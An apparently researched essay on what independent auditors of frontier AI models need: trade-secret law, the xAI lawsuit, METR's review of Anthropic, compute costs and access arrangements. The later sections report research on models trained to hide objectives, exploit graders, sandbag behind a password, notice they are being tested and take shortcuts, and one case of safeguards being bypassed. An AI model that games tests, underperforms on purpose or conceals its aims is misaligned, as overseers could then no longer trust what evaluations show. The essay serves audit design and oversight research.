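The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether disclosure was a taking depended largely on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

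From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto could not claim a taking of data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the new terms and still chose to seek permission to sell. The usual remedy for a taking was compensation, not an order to stop the disclosure.

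A state could therefore tell developers in advance that it will require certain information. But *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits this approach. The Supreme Court held that selling raisins was ordinary commerce, not a special benefit for which the government could demand property, and distinguished it from a permit to sell dangerous pesticides. Developers would say that selling software is more like selling raisins, while a state could argue that the risks of frontier models make them more like pesticides. SB 315 largely avoids the question because it lets developers keep their secrets out of the published report.

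### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI is testing several of these arguments against a different California law, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. It does not require the data themselves.

xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law while its lawsuit continued. It argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, take valuable information without compensation and leave developers unsure what to disclose, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. It also made a compelled-speech claim.

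In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law before trial. He criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), but wrote that the company had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). These statements are compatible because a company seeking to suspend a law before trial normally has to show that it is likely to win, not just that it might. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that the order did not settle whether the law was constitutional.

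In May, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). On 22 July, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief opposing xAI's speech claim. According to its announcement, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Bernal's order is the latest known ruling.

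The order suggests that a developer should identify the specific secret a law would expose and explain the harm, much as the EU's Court of Justice required in *PTC Therapeutics*. A developer challenging SB 315 might find this difficult, since the Act already allows it to redact trade secrets. But a Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI on compelled speech could encourage challenges to the published frameworks that all three state laws depend on, though courts in Illinois, which is in a different federal circuit, would not have to follow it.

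### What METR saw at Anthropic

Developers sometimes give outsiders more information than any American law clearly requires. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

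The team saw data on several stages of training, computing use, internal models' benchmark scores and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

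METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is a problem for SB 315, which identifies frontier models by the computing used to train them, because better methods could let a developer build a very capable model below the threshold.

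Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the details to speed up their own work. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which bear directly on whether the acceleration in AI R&D will continue.

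The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

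Anthropic also controlled part of the investigation itself. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

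SB 315 would have solved only some of these problems. Under the bill, a developer could not lawfully withhold evidence that the auditor needed to assess compliance, but METR was investigating the pace of research, a broader question than compliance. The published report might still have similar gaps, since much of what Anthropic removed could qualify as trade secrets.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This route is unusually powerful because a congressional committee can demand documents for a legitimate legislative purpose and publish them. But it depends on politicians' willingness to use it, and a committee might care more about a public confrontation than a careful technical review.

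### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Anthropic has promised to widen access. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and with Accenture, the consulting firm that helped develop Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge gives auditors no right of entry, but the FTC might investigate a company that publicly made such a promise and deceived customers about keeping it.

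In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded inside companies. It would also limit how quickly AI could take over its own development and let the government block risky training. Embedded evaluators could notice problems that an annual auditor would miss, such as a safety test that staff quietly abandoned before a release. Their independence would depend on who chose them, whether the developer could dismiss them and what they could publish.

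According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The concern is reasonable because established developers can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than new competitors can. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would protect small companies, but not a competitor that had just grown past it.

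Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized Amodei's earlier plan, from September, on different grounds. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company then leading that competition. This concern is a good reason to give a public body the legal power to appoint evaluators and settle disputes over redactions. That would also answer part of Sacks's objection, because Anthropic would no longer control the terms of its own examination.

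## What an audit of a frontier model needs beyond a legal right

An auditor with an undisputed right to a frontier model's weights could do little with the weights alone. The model needs expensive hardware to run, and the weights leave out much of what shapes its answers to users. For some audit questions, the auditor would do better to request something other than the weights.

### What it takes to run the model

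Consider a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

An ordinary portable drive can hold 1,000 gigabytes of model weights. But to answer questions at a useful speed, the whole model normally has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. With 80 gigabytes per accelerator, the weights alone would fill 12.5 of them. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so the auditor would need two servers, leaving 280 gigabytes for the text the model was processing. The auditor would also need the developer's code for running the model.

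Suppose the auditor tests whether the model can complete 20 simulated cyberattacks, with five attempts at each. The result depends partly on how many tokens the model may use per attempt. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute raised this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in one set of cyber tests. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. The table assumes that the 16 accelerators process 5,000 tokens a second in total and rent for $3 an hour each.

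| | 10 million tokens per attempt | 100 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Running time | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| Rental cost | About $2,700 | About $27,000 |

Real speeds and prices could be several times higher or lower, and the auditor's engineers would probably cost more than the hardware. A university could still afford this campaign. Retraining the model would be harder. A common method of adjusting every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which for this model would require 200 accelerators before it processes any text. Methods that need less memory train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

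### The product around the model

A chatbot combines a model with a system prompt, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search. An auditor who tested only the model's weights might report a danger that the filters block, or miss one that appears only when the model can use tools. Testing only the full product can also mislead an auditor. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that fails to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge or may just be following its system prompt.

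The software that manages a model's tools, memory and repeated attempts, which OpenAI calls the harness, can also change the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber exercises with a harness that preserved important information as the interaction grew. An auditor who received the model without that harness would have underestimated what the model could do.

Developers can change a deployed system's prompt or filters without touching the model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding should state the model version and safety settings it depends on, and lapse when they change materially. Nobody has settled what counts as a material change. An auditor investigating a past harm needs the prompt, filters and model version in use at the time, but a request for "the model" might produce only the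 current one.

### Four questions and the access they need

| Audit question | Most useful access | Why the weights alone are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Was a particular work in the training data? | A searchable copy or index of the training data | The model may never repeat a work it learned from |
| Do the answers discriminate? | Many black-box queries, and output logs | They do not record who uses the product or what it tells them |
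| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Unusual ways of querying it, its internal activity, training data and permission to retrain it | Nobody can read an objective directly from the numbers |
| Does a deployed safeguard work? | The complete product, and a version with the safeguard off | Filters are often separate from the model |

Some tests try to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular work was in its training data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists one such test, membership inference. It usually needs more than the text of the model's answers, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and even then it produces evidence rather than a record of what the training data contained. The news organisations suing OpenAI recovered text from few of their works despite extensive testing. A search of the complete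 training data would answer the question much more directly.

An auditor who suspects a particular kind of discrimination can use the Rotterdam method of changing only the person's sex or origin and comparing the answers. This works on a chatbot without access to its internals, though the auditor needs enough queries to measure a small gap. With logs, the auditor can also examine real users' cases.

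It is harder to find a bias nobody has thought of. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained small models to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's bias, and did best on race and worst on age. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but one made the age bias harder to find. With black-box access alone, the investigator did better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

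To test a safeguard, an auditor should attack the product as a capable criminal would. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protection against cyber misuse, its experts found one method that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They applied it automatically with a harness they had built. Black-box access can be enough to show that a safeguard fails, but the auditor would also want to see each filter's decisions to explain the failure, and to test the model with the filters off to learn how much harm the failure could allow.

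### Evidence on hidden objectives

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone were not enough for a rigorous audit. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic that compared different levels of access. Researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader in its training, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

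This result favours deep access, but only one team had restricted access, and the exercise can't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of a mid-sized open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

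With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. One, which pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because models began reporting faults they did not have.

However, the best black-box tools did things a normal chat window doesn't allow. One gave the model fragments of plain text to continue, outside the chat format. Another made it write the user's next message, and a third wrote the beginning of the model's answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) counts these techniques as black-box because the auditor still sees only text. A developer that offered "black-box access" through its ordinary app could therefore exclude the tools that worked best.

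#### When a model explains itself

White-box tools matter more when a model's account of itself is missing or false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow a secret rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, others learned to give a false explanation, and the rest received no training in explaining it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows how often its predictions were right.

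| Information for the agent | Truthful explanations | No training in explaining | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching is a white-box method that traces how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. It was the most useful white-box tool in the study, and most of the others added little or nothing. The authors also proved a limit on what any such tool can add:

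Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the best accuracy achievable from the information in brackets. D is the set of decisions the auditor has seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the white-box reading. I measures how much W reveals about the model's decision Y in a new case X, beyond what the auditor knows from D, V and X. If V accurately describes the model's whole rule, both I and the benefit of looking inside the model are close to zero.

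The models in this study may have been unusually hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that the training had damaged many of the models' general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the models by a different method, one white-box tool tended to improve most on those whose abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to dismiss white-box tools based on tests on small, narrowly trained models.

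#### Models that hide what they can do

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

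The investigating team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. The probes did better than the black-box methods but also raised false alarms. The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, but still classified only two correctly.

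Training was nevertheless the best method. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of models that were hiding it. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor testing for dangerous abilities may not need that proof, because the restored performance shows how dangerous the model could be. The right to retrain a model is therefore particularly valuable in such tests.

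Access to a model's written reasoning can also help auditors. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected it was being tested. Auditors who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

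#### When black-box testing is enough

Black-box testing has practical advantages that these experiments don't measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the same test works on any system, whatever its design, so an auditor can compare competing products. Black-box testing also puts fewer of the developer's secrets at risk. It will often be enough for an auditor who wants to know what a product does to its users, provided that the developer allows many queries and does not tune the product's answers to the test. The case for deeper access is strongest when the model may be concealing something or when an auditor needs to rule out a rare failure.

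### Deep access without a copy

A developer's main objection to white-box access is that someone might steal the model. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. But an auditor can examine a model's internals without taking a copy of the weights, and there are three main ways to arrange this.

With **on-site rooms**, the auditor works on the developer's premises and machines. Tlaie and Farrell consider this the most secure option but think it is hard to arrange internationally, because governments may see foreign inspectors as spies. That is less of a problem for an auditor from the developer's own country. The inspection rooms in the OpenAI lawsuits show that developers can host outsiders, although an audit would also need a right to run experiments. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers. Only the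 few people on such a team see the most sensitive material, and they stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

Through a **remote white-box interface**, the auditor sends instructions over a network to the developer's servers, which run them and return the results. Research projects such as NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric already let scientists study the internal activity of large models in this way. The weights stay on the server, but a patient attacker could use detailed outputs to work out parts of the design, and a careless auditor could expose a password. Developers can reduce the risk of someone stealing the whole model by limiting how fast data can leave the server. At 10 megabits per second, copying the one-terabyte model would take more than nine days.

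A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test questions, and neither sees the other's material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved, and the test took under two hours.

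That trial used GPT-2, an old public model whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. The hypothetical model is more than 600 times that size. Beers and Toner think that scaling up is now mostly an engineering problem, while Tlaie and Farrell thought it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the only known tests as of early 2026 were still on small systems that were not in commercial use.

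| | On-site room | Remote interface | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of theft | Low for the weights, but visitors may remember or smuggle out secrets | Higher, through stolen passwords or detailed outputs | Low, though a very skilled attacker might learn secrets from timing or power use |
| What the developer can see or control | The room, machines and schedule, and possibly the tests | Every request, unless something stops it from keeping logs | The code it approves, but not the auditor's private questions |
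| Can others reproduce the results? | Only if the developer lets them in and has kept the same version | Yes, while the developer keeps the version available | Yes, if both sides keep their material and approve another run |

The developer's control over an audit can be as serious a problem as theft. In the OpenMined trial, Anthropic could see the institute's test code and refuse any computation. A developer with that power could block the experiment most likely to embarrass it. The European Commission can partly avoid this problem by ordering a provider to turn off its logs, but most auditors would have to negotiate for that.

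An auditor also needs to know that the model under test is the one the public uses. Tlaie and Farrell suggest comparing file hashes, which match only if the tested weights are identical to the released ones. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the developer gave the true hash for the released model, and would have to check the filters and system prompt separately.

A remote interface seems the most practical choice for most audits of a model's internals today. It works with very large models, and another auditor can repeat the tests without travelling. On-site work makes more sense for training data and internal documents, because the auditor may need to ask staff to explain them. Secure hardware would be especially useful for secret test questions, such as those about biological weapons, if it can handle frontier models.

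### Proposed access standards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make this more definite:

- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. It might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** adds limited access to internals, such as word probabilities and retraining on the auditor's own data, along with substantial information. It might suit a release with much greater abilities.
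- **AL3** provides full white-box access and comprehensive information. It might suit an exceptionally large advance, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

The levels would make it easier to compare what different developers offer, but they don't match the four audit questions very well. Someone checking whether a book is in the training data needs the dataset searches that fall under comprehensive information, but doesn't need to see the model's internal activity. A request should still name each item, as with "white-box access".

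The four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The paper recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. Its near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, at which auditors rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer, but this would require methods that are not yet ready, such as tracking a company's computing power closely enough to detect an undisclosed model. The paper also proposes that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, much as courts must under the Product Liability Directive.

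AEF-1, a shorter standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is studying. It also bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Developers have published their own approach through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which presents outside assessments as a supplement to internal ones "where appropriate". In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include the EU, Britain and the United States, published guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators.

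OpenAI focuses on what evaluators should report: the exact system they tested, its tools and safeguards, the budget, and their checks for cheating or deliberate underperformance. These details can change a result considerably. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

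Time is the easiest condition to write into an agreement, but developers have often given auditors little of it. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The larger test campaign on the hypothetical model takes 23 days of continuous running, which would fit into the code's four weeks. To finish it in one week, an auditor would need more than three times as many accelerators.
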